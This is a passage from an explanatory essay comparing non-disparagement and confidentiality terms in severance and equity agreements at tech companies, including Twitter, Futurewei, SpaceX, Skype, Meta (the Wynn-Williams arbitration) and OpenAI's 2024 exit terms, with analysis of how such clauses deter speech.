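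The clause binds only the employee and has no end date. She promises not to make "defamatory or disparaging" statements to anyone about the company, its businesses, its employees or its officers. The model agreement has no clause keeping its terms confidential, so she could normally still tell a colleague how much she received.

Two other sentences weaken her position less obviously. In one, she agrees that the terms "are the product of mutual negotiation and compromise", even if nobody negotiated them. In the other, both sides agree that they took part in the drafting. This is meant to prevent courts from resolving ambiguous wording against the side that wrote it, as they often do. An engineer disputing what "disparaging" means may lose one of her better arguments.

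The model's savings clause is better than Meta's because it is in the same paragraph as the ban and mentions federal labour law generally. But it preserves rights only "to the extent that such rights cannot be waived by agreement", and most engineers would need a lawyer to tell them which rights cannot be waived.

Practical Law's *Separation and Release of Claims Agreement (CA)*, a California model from Thomson Reuters, also includes confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. Practical Law's *Separation and Release of Claims Agreement Clause (CO)* describes a Colorado law that restricts such clauses where they concern alleged discrimination or unfair employment practices. Among other conditions, the law requires these clauses to be mutual and to contain explicit exceptions, so a Colorado startup founder who used Priori Legal's one-way clause unchanged could unknowingly break the law.

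DLA Piper's *Breaking up is hard to do* (2025) warns that outdated forms can create unintended liability. It tells employers to delete broad bans on disparaging the company to government officials, or at least to add a sentence protecting truthful cooperation with investigators.

A startup short of cash can also offer other consideration for these promises. Catapult's *Individual Separation and Release Guide* (2023) suggests letting the employee keep a laptop or reimbursing the cost of staying on the company health plan.

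The model agreements show the terms a small company gets if it changes nothing. They are weaker evidence of what employees sign, because nobody has counted how many companies use them or how many delete the non-disparagement clause.

### Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon laid off about half its staff. Hundreds of them received their separation agreements by email on 7 January 2023, many in their spam folders. The Los Angeles Times' *Laid-off Twitter workers feared meager severance deals* (2023) describes a product designer's copy, which offered one month's severance of $17,250. Anyone who signed gave up the right to sue and any payout from pending class actions, and promised not to speak negatively about Twitter, its management or Musk. Fortune (2023) reported that an accompanying document ruled out negotiation, and that as many as 5,500 people were due to receive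 the agreement.

Lisa Bloom, a lawyer for some of the former Twitter employees, objected most strongly to how long the silence would last. "EVER. FOR LIFE," she wrote in a post that SFist's *Laid-Off Twitter Employees Finally Get Severance Offers* (2023) reproduces. Lifelong silence is a lot to ask for a month's pay, but Meta's 2022 form had no time limit either, and neither does Priori Legal's model.

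Shannon Liss-Riordan, who represented employees in three class actions, had a stronger objection to a clause that barred signers from voluntarily helping anyone with a case against Twitter but required them to help Twitter defend itself. Signers could still testify under a subpoena or court order, but she said the clause would make it difficult to gather witnesses. A former colleague's promise not to help could therefore weaken the claims of people who had refused the money.

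When the NLRB ruled against McLaren Macomb that February, Bloom said Twitter had broken the law merely by making the offer, according to *NLRB to Elon and other tech CEOs* (Hetzner, 2023). Liss-Riordan was more cautious. In the Los Angeles Times' *Gag order ruling could free up ex-Twitter employees to criticize Elon Musk* (2023), she called the issue "far from settled" and said someone would have to risk being sued by the company to test it in court. Catherine Fisk, a labour-law professor at Berkeley, pointed out that the ruling covered only overbroad clauses, and that a company could add an exception for speech the law protects.

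In the same article, a worker laid off from Alphabet said her agreement contained a non-disparagement clause. This is a little evidence that Google's layoff form had such a clause, but it is one person's account. She doesn't quote the clause, and Google's wording on criticism is not public.

Twitter may also have offered too little to make its agreement binding. Before Musk's purchase, a companywide email had described a severance package that included extra pay for long service, bonuses and the cash value of some shares. Former employees sued for $500 million, arguing that Twitter had not paid the severance it owed them. If they were right, one month's pay was less than Twitter already owed and could not have been consideration for a promise of silence. A court is unlikely to decide the question, because the parties reached a tentative settlement on undisclosed terms in August 2025, according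 to the Associated Press' *Former Twitter employees settle lawsuit* (2025).

### Futurewei

Futurewei, a US affiliate of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, used a confidentiality clause that covered the severance agreement's existence as well as its terms, making it stricter than Meta's in that respect. In February 2023 the company told Vinay Kulkarni, who worked in research and development, that it was closing its office in Bellevue, Washington. He signed the agreement in April and received about $91,000 and other benefits.

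The judge's decision in *Futurewei Technologies, Inc* (Ringler, 2025) reproduces the clause in full. Kulkarni could discuss the agreement only with his immediate family, lawyer, and accountant or tax adviser, except where the law or a dispute over the agreement required wider disclosure. If he broke this promise, Futurewei could generally recover its legal costs without proving that the disclosure had harmed it. He also had to state that he had not already told anyone else, so an employee who had compared offers with a colleague before signing would have made a false statement by signing.

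On 18 September 2025, Judge Robert Ringler found the clause unlawful because it made Kulkarni give up his right to discuss the severance package with former colleagues, and Futurewei had made no effort to narrow the clause. He ordered the company to withdraw the overbroad wording and notify everyone who had signed. The order does not require anyone to return money. Like the order against Meta, it is a recommendation to the board.

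The General Counsel challenged only the confidentiality clause, so it is unclear from the case whether Futurewei also prohibited criticism. Still, the case shows that an ordinary technical employee can receive a substantial sum under an agreement he isn't allowed to acknowledge, which is why a survey of former employees would probably have missed him.

### How private shares give an employer leverage

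Kulkarni's decision was about cash, but an engineer leaving a private company may have more at stake in shares, which she cannot sell on a stock exchange. The standard paperwork in SpaceX's *2024 Equity Incentive Plan* (2024) shows several ways the value of those shares can depend on her former employer.

The deadline for exercising stock options puts pressure on departing employees. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. An employee earns this right when the option vests, but she does not own the share until she pays for it. SpaceX's options normally expire 60 days after someone leaves, or immediately if the company dismisses them for cause (serious misconduct).

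Suppose an engineer leaves a startup with 10,000 vested options. The exercise price is $5 and the shares are now worth $40 each. She needs $50,000 to buy them. If her $350,000 gain is taxed at 40%, she also needs $140,000 for tax. She must find $190,000 within 60 days to buy shares she cannot yet sell, or lose options worth $210,000 after tax. Under SpaceX's agreement, some employees can cover the tax by giving up part of their shares, but only if the company approves.

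The startup could offer the engineer five more years to exercise her options if she signs a separation agreement. SpaceX's plan allows the company and an employee to agree on a different exercise period. The company would spend no cash on the extension, though it may dilute other shareholders if options that would have expired become shares. The extension could be worth more to her than the $107,700 severance in the earlier illustration. It would also probably count as consideration, because she had no right to the extra time.

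Even if she buys the shares, she needs permission to sell them. SpaceX's agreement requires the board's consent and says the company does not intend to approve sales to buyers it considers "unfriendly", sales through a broker, or sales of only part of a holding. Even after consenting, SpaceX has a right of first refusal, which gives it 30 days to buy the shares on the outside buyer's terms. A sale that breaks these rules is void, and SpaceX may take the shares.

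Employees therefore rely on tender offers, in which a company or its investors offer to buy shares from existing holders. HR Grapevine (2024) reports that SpaceX held company buybacks about twice a year. An employer that chooses who may take part can reward or punish a former employee without adding to her severance pay. It could make access to the next sale a term of her separation agreement. Or, without any contract, it could leave her unsure whether she will be allowed to sell, so that she has to decide whether a critical blog post is worth the risk.

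Restrictions can also reach shares that an employee acquired earlier. Anyone who accepts a new option grant under SpaceX's 2024 form agrees that its transfer limits and right of first refusal apply to all the company shares they already hold. The employee gets the new grant in return for agreeing, but someone who refuses loses it after 30 days.

Private companies have ordinary reasons to control who owns their shares. They may want to keep competitors out, and some sales could cause them to lose an exemption from securities rules. These reasons justify vetting buyers, but they are much less persuasive for excluding one former employee from a sale in which the company itself is the buyer.

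### Skype's repurchase right

A repurchase right lets a company buy back an employee's shares even if she doesn't want to sell. If the company pays the market price, she loses only future gains, but if it pays what she originally paid, she also loses all the gains so far.

Skype used the harsher version, a right to buy back shares at the price set when the options were granted. An investor group led by the private-equity firm Silver Lake, which bought the company from eBay in 2009, obtained this right, according to Om.co's *Skype's Latest Stock Option Mess*. Yee Lee joined in March 2010 with options on 750 shares that vested over five years. When he resigned a year later to join a startup, he expected to keep the 20% that had vested, but Skype told him those options had no financial value.

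Lee (2011) wrote on his blog that the right applied to anyone who resigned or was dismissed for cause. By that account, an employee who was laid off would have kept their vested options. Lee had not criticised Skype before it applied the rule, and neither he nor the press reported that the company had asked him to sign anything to keep his shares.

The repurchase terms were hard to find. In *Skype*, Primack (2011) quotes a passage on page three of the eleven-page option agreement that refers the reader to a separate partnership agreement for those terms. He called it "intentionally incomprehensible". He was guessing about the intent, but Lee had worked for nine employers since 1999 and still misunderstood what he had signed.

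Primack (2011), in *Skype's stock situation*, described the practice as foreign to Silicon Valley startups. Two corporate lawyers told him that such arrangements were not uncommon at companies owned by private-equity firms, though they usually applied only to top executives. Even at Skype they did not cover everyone, since many former eBay employees had more conventional options. Primack also quoted a reader who asked why someone who leaves early should share in value that takes years to create. That is a fair reason to make people wait five years before anything vests, but not to tell employees, as Skype did, that a fifth of their options had vested after one year if resigning would make those options worthless.

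### SpaceX's buybacks and share sales

TechCrunch reported in March 2024 that SpaceX could buy back vested shares within six months of an employee leaving for any reason, and could take them without payment if it had fired the person for cause. It could also ban current and former employees from tender offers for reasons including "an act of dishonesty against the company" and breaking written company policies. Mary Russell, a lawyer who specialises in stock options, said it was unusual to exclude people from share sales for misconduct, and for a venture-backed startup to be able to buy back vested shares from people who had done nothing wrong.

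SpaceX's 2024 option agreement confirms the buyback terms. The company pays fair market value, which its board determines, but pays $0 after a dismissal for cause. "Cause" includes fraud, disclosing confidential information and materially breaking any company policy, and the company alone decides whether it applies.

An employee who lost her shares this way would have one promising argument. The plan sets the repurchase price for vested shares at fair market value and makes no exception for cause. Under both the plan and the option agreement, the plan prevails if the two conflict. However, SpaceX has the power to interpret both documents, and a dispute would go to private arbitration.

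For comparison with OpenAI's equity terms, what matters most is what triggered these powers.

| Power | Trigger | What the holder gets | Was criticism a stated trigger? | Was refusing to sign on departure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skype repurchase, reported 2011 | Resignation or dismissal for cause | The grant price, so no gain | No | No |
| SpaceX buyback, 2024 agreement | Departure for any reason | Fair market value, or $0 after dismissal for cause | No, but criticism that broke company policy could lead to dismissal for cause | No |
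| SpaceX exclusion from share sales, reported 2024 | Dishonesty, breaking written policies and other reasons | Keeps the shares but cannot sell them in the tender offer | Not among the reported reasons | Not among the reported reasons |

SpaceX's terms are less reassuring than Skype's because they give the company discretion. SpaceX cannot dismiss someone over a blog post after they have resigned, but the definition of cause sets no deadline for deciding how to classify the departure. The company could also buy back a critic's shares at market value and let a quieter colleague keep theirs, because the agreement does not require it to treat them alike.

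One former employee told TechCrunch that SpaceX pushes departing employees to accept a non-disparagement agreement, using either a carrot or a stick. The person didn't say the stick was the shares, but did describe the equity terms as a way of keeping former staff under control. This is a single anonymous account, but there is other evidence that SpaceX used such clauses. In March 2024 the NLRB's prosecutors accused it of putting unlawful confidentiality and non-disparagement terms in severance agreements nationwide, according to Wilentz's *Update on Severance Agreements* (2024). SpaceX sued, arguing that the agency's actions were unconstitutional. Insurance Journal's *SpaceX Forced Workers to Sign Illegal Severance Agreements, Claims NLRB* (2024) described the provisions as common in severance agreements, so SpaceX differed from other companies in its share terms.

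Going public removes much of this leverage. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) offered the company's shares for trading on Nasdaq that June. Under the 2024 option agreement, the repurchase right and the right of first refusal end when the company first offers shares to the public, but employees must still wait at least 180 days before selling.

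## What happens when a former employee speaks

When a former employee criticises a company that has already paid their severance and controls none of their shares, the company can rely only on the contract. Enforcing it costs money and draws attention to the criticism, so a clause that thousands of people sign may lead to very few legal disputes.

### How often companies enforce the clause

Nobody knows exactly how rarely companies enforce these terms, because warning letters are private, arbitration usually is too, and settlements often forbid both sides to discuss them. Companies probably seldom sue, because the damage from a remark is hard to prove, as Ogletree Deakins concedes, and an ordinary engineer may not have much money to recover. Still, a company can sue and win, as one did in Georgia against former employees who had truthfully described a fraud investigation.

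A low enforcement rate among signers is also a poor guide to the risk of speaking. Suppose 10,000 people sign the clause, 50 of them publicly criticise the company, and it takes action against five. It has enforced the clause against 0.05% of signers but 10% of critics. The second figure is the relevant one for an engineer deciding whether to publish a post. It would probably be higher for a bestselling book and lower for an anonymous review.

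The cheapest step for a company is to have its lawyers send a letter that quotes the clause and asks the former employee to delete what she wrote. If she complies, the public may never learn that the company enforced the clause. If the company still owes her money, it can stop paying. Microsoft could presumably have threatened Steven Sinofsky with this until he received his last shares in 2016. A company that has already paid a lump sum has to ask for it back and, if she refuses, bring a claim.

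The claim goes to court or to arbitration, and the company can seek an injunction as well as damages. American courts are very reluctant to impose a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before anyone has ruled it unlawful. An arbitrator may be more willing to do so, as in Meta's dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, joined Facebook in July 2011 and became its director of global public policy. The company, now called Meta, fired her on 24 August 2017. *Complaint* (2026), which Selendy Gay, one of her law firms, wrote to win a lawsuit, is the fullest account of what followed. It alleges that Meta fired her while she was gathering evidence that her supervisor had sexually harassed her, about four weeks after an internal investigation cleared him. Meta spokesman Andy Stone has said the company fired her for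 "poor performance and toxic behavior" and that the investigation found her allegations misleading and unfounded.

She signed a separation agreement on 7 September 2017, two weeks after her dismissal. Some reports get this wrong. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026), for example, says she signed the non-disparagement promise when she joined.

The agreement barred "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments", a phrase Meta later used in its 2022 layoff form. She could express good-faith opinions about Meta in later jobs only if they were not disparaging. In return, Meta promised not to issue disparaging statements about her.

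Meta says she accepted $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. She says she also had to sign to keep health cover for herself and her two children, and to claim more than $300,000 in business expenses she had paid herself, including hotel rooms for Mark Zuckerberg. By her account, Meta then repaid about $18,000 and refused the remaining $311,000.

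#### From silence to a memoir

Wynn-Williams says the clause for years deterred her from speaking fully. She says she changed her mind partly because of two statements the company made. In 2018, Facebook announced that it would stop forcing employees to arbitrate sexual-harassment claims. In 2022, Meta's board told shareholders that it did not require staff to sign "employment agreements" with non-disparagement clauses that would prevent them from discussing workplace conduct.

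Later that year, Meta began offering separation agreements with a non-disparagement clause to thousands of laid-off staff. The board's statement may have been literally accurate, since employment and separation agreements are different documents, but a former employee could easily have thought it covered both.

In April 2024 she agreed to submit a 78-page whistleblower report to the SEC. That December she signed a contract with Macmillan to publish her memoir, *Careless People*. The book accuses Meta's executives of harassment and the company of trying to win favour with Chinese officials. Meta calls it "riddled with false claims".

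#### The emergency order

Macmillan planned to publish the book in the United States on 11 March 2025. On 7 March, Meta began arbitration against Wynn-Williams and her publishers and asked for an emergency order to stop publication. The arbitrator held a hearing on publication day without her. She says Meta sent notice only to a defunct email address, then delivered the resulting order to her working email address and her home in London.

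The arbitrator ruled on 12 March that he had no power over the publishers, who had not signed Wynn-Williams's agreement, so the book stayed on sale. But he ordered her to stop promoting it and to stop making critical comments about Meta, except where her agreement allowed them. He also ordered her to retract earlier comments as far as she could. The order applied "regardless of whether Ms. Wynn-Williams believes her statements are true or false".

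Stone wrote the same day that the ruling "affirms" that her "false and defamatory book" should never have been published. But the order applies to true and false statements alike, so it cannot show that the book is false. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* that Meta has also said an arbitrator "already ruled" that the book broke her agreement. Her lawyers at Selendy Gay reply that the order made no finding about the book's contents. The order's provisional status supports them, since a second arbitrator still had to hold a full hearing on whether she had broken the agreement.

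Wynn-Williams asked the emergency arbitrator to withdraw the order, and he refused on 31 March. According to her complaint, he suggested that she could not talk informally with American or European legislators, because they might repeat her criticisms. She testified before a Senate subcommittee nine days later.

The order kept the author from promoting the book. She says she has declined hundreds of invitations to speak about it and that Macmillan cut back its publicity. The book still reached number one on the *New York Times* bestseller list, and Meta's action may have helped sales.

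#### Penalties for appearing in public

The two sides paused the arbitration to try mediation, but by March 2026 they were fighting again. Meta accused Wynn-Williams of "flagrant violations" of the order for speaking at British events on subjects such as AI and digital warfare, and submitted photographs that one of its lawyers had taken at an event. She says she never mentioned Meta or the book at any of the events. According to her complaint, Meta argued that other people there referred to the book or held up copies, and that organisers used it in publicity.

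Meta asked for a $1,500 penalty for each alleged violation of the order, plus its legal fees and any income she earned from the events. In April the second arbitrator left that request undecided. According to her complaint, he said she would probably violate the order by appearing at any place where she knew, or should have known, that the book would be on sale or that her presence would likely encourage sales.

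On 31 May she joined a panel at the Hay literary festival in Wales and sat in silence. She had asked the organisers not to sell her book, and they agreed. Meta requested further penalties anyway, noting that the other two panellists were critics of the company.

Those penalties are much smaller than what Meta is seeking under the separation agreement: $50,000 for each breach, other damages, and her proceeds from related book sales. At $50,000 each, 16 breaches would cost her $800,000, more than the whole payment Meta says she accepted. The total also depends on how an arbitrator counts breaches, such as whether an interview is a single breach or each critical remark in it is a separate one.

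#### The federal lawsuit

On 25 June 2026, Wynn-Williams sued Meta in federal court in California. She asked the court to cancel the emergency order, halt the arbitration and declare her separation agreement unenforceable.

Her lawyers' main objection to the order is that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The weakness of this objection is that the amendment restrains the government, while Meta is a private company enforcing a promise she made. Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that a judge may cancel an arbitrator's order if no court could lawfully have issued it. It cites *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which the Supreme Court held that courts could not enforce private agreements to keep Black families out of a neighbourhood.

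Courts regularly enforce promises of confidentiality, though, so the argument probably cannot defeat every contract that limits speech. It is more persuasive against the parts of the order that go beyond her contract. Her promise not to criticise Meta did not include staying away from festivals where someone might sell her book.

Her lawyers are trying to stop the arbitration partly by relying on a federal law that lets people who allege sexual harassment go to court even if they agreed in advance to arbitrate. They have to show that a dispute over a memoir "relates to" harassment. Meta could answer that much of the book is about other things, such as China, and that the harassment dispute had already begun when she signed. Her lawyers also say that Meta's 2018 announcement prevents it from insisting on arbitration.

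Wynn-Williams challenges the separation agreement partly on grounds of duress. Courts rarely accept financial need alone as duress, as the EEOC's example of the grandmother shows. Her argument about the expenses is stronger. California generally requires employers to repay necessary business costs, so Meta may have made her sign to get money it already owed her. If so, the expenses also could not have been consideration for the agreement. But $780,000 in new money would be ample consideration, and a judge may ask why she waited almost nine years to challenge the agreement. If she succeeds, the court might require her to return what she received.

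Her lawyers also argue that the clause was an unfair labour practice. Federal labour law does not protect supervisors, but being a director does not by itself make her one. Supervisor status depends largely on whether someone can use independent judgment in managing people, which is probably why the complaint calls her the "nominal leader" of her teams and says she needed executives' approval to hire staff and spend money.

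At a hearing in August 2026, Wynn-Williams urged the judge to throw out the order. Meta replied that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted the $780,000. The second arbitrator had planned his full hearing for October. On 4 December, Wilkins said Wynn-Williams still could not promote the book. There were no reports by then of a ruling by the judge or a final decision in the arbitration.

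### Why a rarely enforced clause can still deter

Very few engineers will write a bestseller about their former employer, and Meta's treatment of Wynn-Williams is a poor guide to how the company would respond to a critical blog post. The case could still affect what engineers write, because a small chance of a very large loss may be worse than a small loss that is almost certain.

Economists compare such risks by expected cost, the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. Suppose an engineer plans four critical posts about her former employer, and her agreement sets damages at $50,000 per breach, the rate Meta is seeking from Wynn-Williams. If she fights and loses, she owes $200,000 in damages and $100,000 to cover both sides' legal fees. The probabilities below are invented.

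| What the company does | Probability | Cost to her | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.5% | $0 | $0 |
| Sends a warning letter, and she pays a lawyer for advice | 10% | $2,000 | $200 |
| Starts arbitration, and she settles | 1% | $60,000 | $600 |
| Starts arbitration, and she loses | 0.5% | $300,000 | $1,500 |
| Total | 100% | | $2,300 |

The worst outcome has a 1 in 200 chance of happening, but it makes up about two-thirds of the expected cost. If publishing is worth less than $2,300 to her, she has a financial reason to keep quiet. That will often be true, since most people earn nothing from criticising a former employer. They do it out of anger or conscience, or to warn others.

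The calculation probably understates the deterrent for most people. A $300,000 loss could take someone's savings and home, and many people would give up much more than $1,500 to avoid a one-in-200 chance of that. The engineer also has to guess the probabilities, and she may guess too high after reading about Wynn-Williams. One well-publicised case can therefore discourage thousands of people the company would never have pursued. Selendy Gay alleges that Meta intends this effect, while Meta says Wynn-Williams is using the legal process to sell books.

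A reasonable objection to this model is that people don't usually calculate expected costs before posting on the internet, and many will have forgotten the clause or never understood it. Others may keep quiet because they feel bound by a promise or want a good reference. In those cases, the chance of a lawsuit explains little about whether people speak.

#### Evidence from people who signed

Wynn-Williams says the clause kept her quiet for years, which is consistent with her signing in 2017 and agreeing to publish in 2024. But she has a legal interest in saying so, and the time it takes to write a book could explain some of the delay. The former Clark Distribution Systems employee who was afraid to help a labour-board investigator is a better witness in one respect, because he wasn't selling a book.

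Individual stories cannot show how common such fears are, partly because people who speak out are much easier to find than people who stay silent. One former Meta employee signed the 2022 agreement and still filed the charge that led a judge to find it unlawful.

Sockin, Sojourner and Starr avoided this problem by using new state limits on NDAs to test whether the agreements had been keeping workers quiet. Glassdoor reviews became more negative after states narrowed the agreements, which suggests that workers had not simply been ignoring them.

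This is the best evidence that restrictions on speech deter people whom employers are unlikely to sue. Glassdoor reviews are anonymous, so most reviewers probably faced little risk even before the laws changed. But the new laws also attracted publicity, and news coverage of harassment and discrimination may have made workers more willing to complain. That would have made reviews more negative even if few people had worried about their NDAs.

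The results also concern only NDAs, so the size of the effect for separation agreements is unknown. A non-disparagement clause might deter more people, because it plainly covers a bad review and a person who has just signed it may still remember it. Or it might deter fewer, because former employees no longer fear being fired.

### Harm to people who never signed

If these clauses do keep people quiet, a severance deal can be bad for job seekers, users, investors and regulators, who had no say in it, even if the employee and the company agreed to it freely.

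Suppose a former engineer knows that managers on her old team routinely humiliate junior staff. Over the next few years, 200 people will consider joining that team, and each would pay $500 to know this in advance. The information is worth $100,000 to them, but she cannot collect that money. If the company offers her $5,000 for her silence, she gains by accepting, but the job seekers lose far more. Economists call a loss that a deal imposes on outsiders an externality, the word Sockin and his co-authors use in their title.

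Employers that treat people well also lose, because they have more trouble proving they are different if every company can pay former staff not to complain.

Silence can hurt a company's users in a similar way. Selendy Gay alleges that Facebook tracked when teenage girls deleted selfies and showed them beauty ads when they did. If this is true, parents had good reason to want to know. Facebook said at the time that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state. According to the complaint, even Wynn-Williams, a director at the company, learned of the practice only after someone leaked a sales presentation.

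Some of what former employees want to say is not useful to outsiders, because it is false, or true but trivial or malicious. The example above leaves out the harm to job seekers who turn down a good team because an angry former colleague lied about it. But a ban on criticism suppresses accurate warnings along with false ones, and companies can already sue for defamation. Meta has called Wynn-Williams's book defamatory but, according to her complaint, has never brought a defamation claim. Under the separation agreement, Meta does not have to prove that anything in the book is false.

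#### How employers reply

Employers can argue that the clause protects people as well as companies. A manager named in a former employee's viral post may have no practical way to respond, and a defamation suit could take years and cost more than it recovers. This is a good reason to restrict personal attacks on junior staff, but a much weaker one for a clause that also covers products and business decisions, as Meta's did.

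Companies can also say that they are paying to end a dispute. Amazon gave this reason in 2022, and it applies fairly well to Wynn-Williams, who left amid serious accusations on both sides and, according to Meta, accepted a large sum. A company might refuse to settle such a case if the other party could publish the accusations the next day, and the employee would then have to sue or get nothing.

Savings clauses and whistleblower laws keep official channels open, and this is the most direct answer to the argument about outsiders. Regulators can investigate in confidence and check an accusation before the public hears it, which is fairer to the accused. Wynn-Williams reported to the SEC and the Justice Department and testified before the Senate while bound by her agreement.

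Official channels are a poor substitute for public criticism, though, when conduct is harmful but legal. No agency will warn job seekers about an arrogant manager or tell users that an app is badly built. Regulators also rely on journalists and public complaints to learn what to investigate, and legislators need to hear about harms that existing law does not cover. If Wynn-Williams's account of the March 2025 ruling is accurate, the emergency arbitrator thought her agreement ruled out even an informal conversation with legislators.

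## How AI labs' exit terms compare with the baseline

Meta says it paid Sarah Wynn-Williams $780,000 under the agreement that now stops her from promoting her book. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees for a similar non-disparagement promise, and in return let them keep equity they had already earned.

### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI's exit terms became public on 17 May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) described them in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. The exit agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

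OpenAI paid employees partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. Under the papers they signed when they joined, employees who left would lose those units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days. A general release is usually just a release of claims, so new recruits who read this carefully could have expected to give up only their right to sue. But the document OpenAI gave departing employees also restricted what they could say. Former colleagues who had already signed couldn't warn those leaving without breaking their own agreements.

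*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post that tried to find out which former staff were still bound by the agreement, quotes its main clauses. Departing employees promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". They also promised to keep the terms confidential "now and forever" and accepted liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke the agreement.

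OpenAI's ban on disparagement was limited by the words "reasonably calculated to harm", so an engineer could have argued that she wrote a sober critique of its safety testing to inform readers, with no aim of hurting the company. Meta's 2022 form had no such limit and covered any "critical" comment, so OpenAI's ban was arguably narrower. A separate clause forbade interfering with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and others. According to the post, this covered almost anything that might damage the business. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed, thought it was only meant to stop people taking business relationships away from OpenAI.

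The post estimated that more than 500 former employees may have signed, based on an incomplete list of people who had left rather than a count of signatures. Piper wrote in reply that OpenAI had not offered the agreement to Geoffrey Irving, later research director of the UK AI Safety Institute, which she took as some evidence that the company had not always applied the policy uniformly. Another former employee, who worked there in 2017 when OpenAI was still purely a non-profit, had an exit agreement that put no equity at risk because there was none.

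OpenAI's separation letter gave people 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their units. But in two cases Vox reviewed for Piper's second article, on 22 May, the exit documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative answered that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, the representative warned that refusing could affect the employee's equity and said OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

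When one former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed the threat. Its new documents said he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Tender offers were the only practical way to sell, as they were at SpaceX before it went public, so he would have kept his units but been unable to sell them. The documents of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity gave it absolute discretion over who could sell. They also let it reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone who was dismissed.

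If a researcher earning $200,000 a year resigned with vested units worth $2 million, most technology companies would neither offer her severance nor ask her for a non-disparagement promise. If Meta laid her off after six years, refusing to sign would cost her about $107,700 in severance. At OpenAI, refusing to sign put at risk the $2 million in units she already had. Even if she thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat, her expected loss would be $200,000. That loss would be smaller than the cost of refusing Meta's severance only if she were about 95% sure that OpenAI was bluffing.

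### The apology and the release

OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Vox then reported that Altman had signed the holding company's documents in April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. These signatures make the provision harder to dismiss as an obscure drafting error, particularly as company representatives were citing it in emails that spring. They don't prove that either man understood the policy, because executives sometimes sign documents they haven't read.

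Even if OpenAI never cancelled any equity, as it claimed, that is weak evidence of how much pressure people were under, because a threat that persuades nearly everyone to sign rarely has to be carried out. Daniel Kokotajlo evidently believed the threat. He resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, and said publicly that he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum. OpenAI's statement also didn't address the possibility of excluding someone from every share sale, which it could do without cancelling their equity.

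On 22 May OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It also told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers, according to a message quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

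The release emails varied, and some freed people from the ban on disparagement but not from the duty to keep the agreement secret. One former employee wanted to announce the release, realised that this would disclose the agreement's existence, and wrote to OpenAI for permission. Beth Barnes, who runs research at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pointed out that her agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so an informal email might not be enough. Even so, Piper was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. About half a dozen former employees she had already spoken to told her they were now free. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email. People who left before 2019 sometimes had to ask.

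Departing employees would normally welcome a mutual clause, but OpenAI's exception for these clauses left those who had one bound after their colleagues were released. Piper said the exception covered Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the people who left to found Anthropic, a rival AI lab. Hilton made a similar guess about Anthropic's founders. If they are right, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic may have promised not to criticise each other.

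Most other former employees could now criticize OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to support Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit roots. They might have done so anyway, but under the old terms the accusation could have put their equity at risk.

### Feature by feature

The baseline column below describes the agreement a laid-off engineer at a large technology company would probably receive. Individual agreements vary.

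| Feature | Baseline | Meta's 2022 form | OpenAI before the May 2024 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asked | People offered severance pay | Laid-off staff offered severance pay | Leavers generally, including people who resigned, with some exceptions |
| What they get in return | Severance pay | Severance pay | Keeping equity that had already vested |
| What refusal costs | The severance pay | The severance pay | Possible loss of vested equity, or of the chance to sell it |
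| Scope | Negative statements, true or false | "Disparaging, critical, or otherwise detrimental" comments to anyone | Disparaging or derogatory statements reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation |
| Duration | Often no end date | No end date | For life |
| Secrecy | Often covers the terms, occasionally the agreement's existence | Covers the terms, with exceptions for family, tax advisers, arbitrators and courts | Covers the terms and existence |
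| Time to decide | At least 21 or 45 days to release age claims if over 40; no fixed federal minimum for others | Not reported | Seven days in two documented cases |
| Remedy for a breach | Damages, sometimes a fixed sum, or an injunction | Not reported for this form; a 2017 agreement set $50,000 per breach | All damages, plus possible loss of vested equity |

OpenAI's non-disparagement term lasted for life, and Meta's form also had no end date. OpenAI's secrecy clause was stricter than Meta's because it covered the agreement's existence, but Futurewei imposed the same restriction on an employee who received $91,000.

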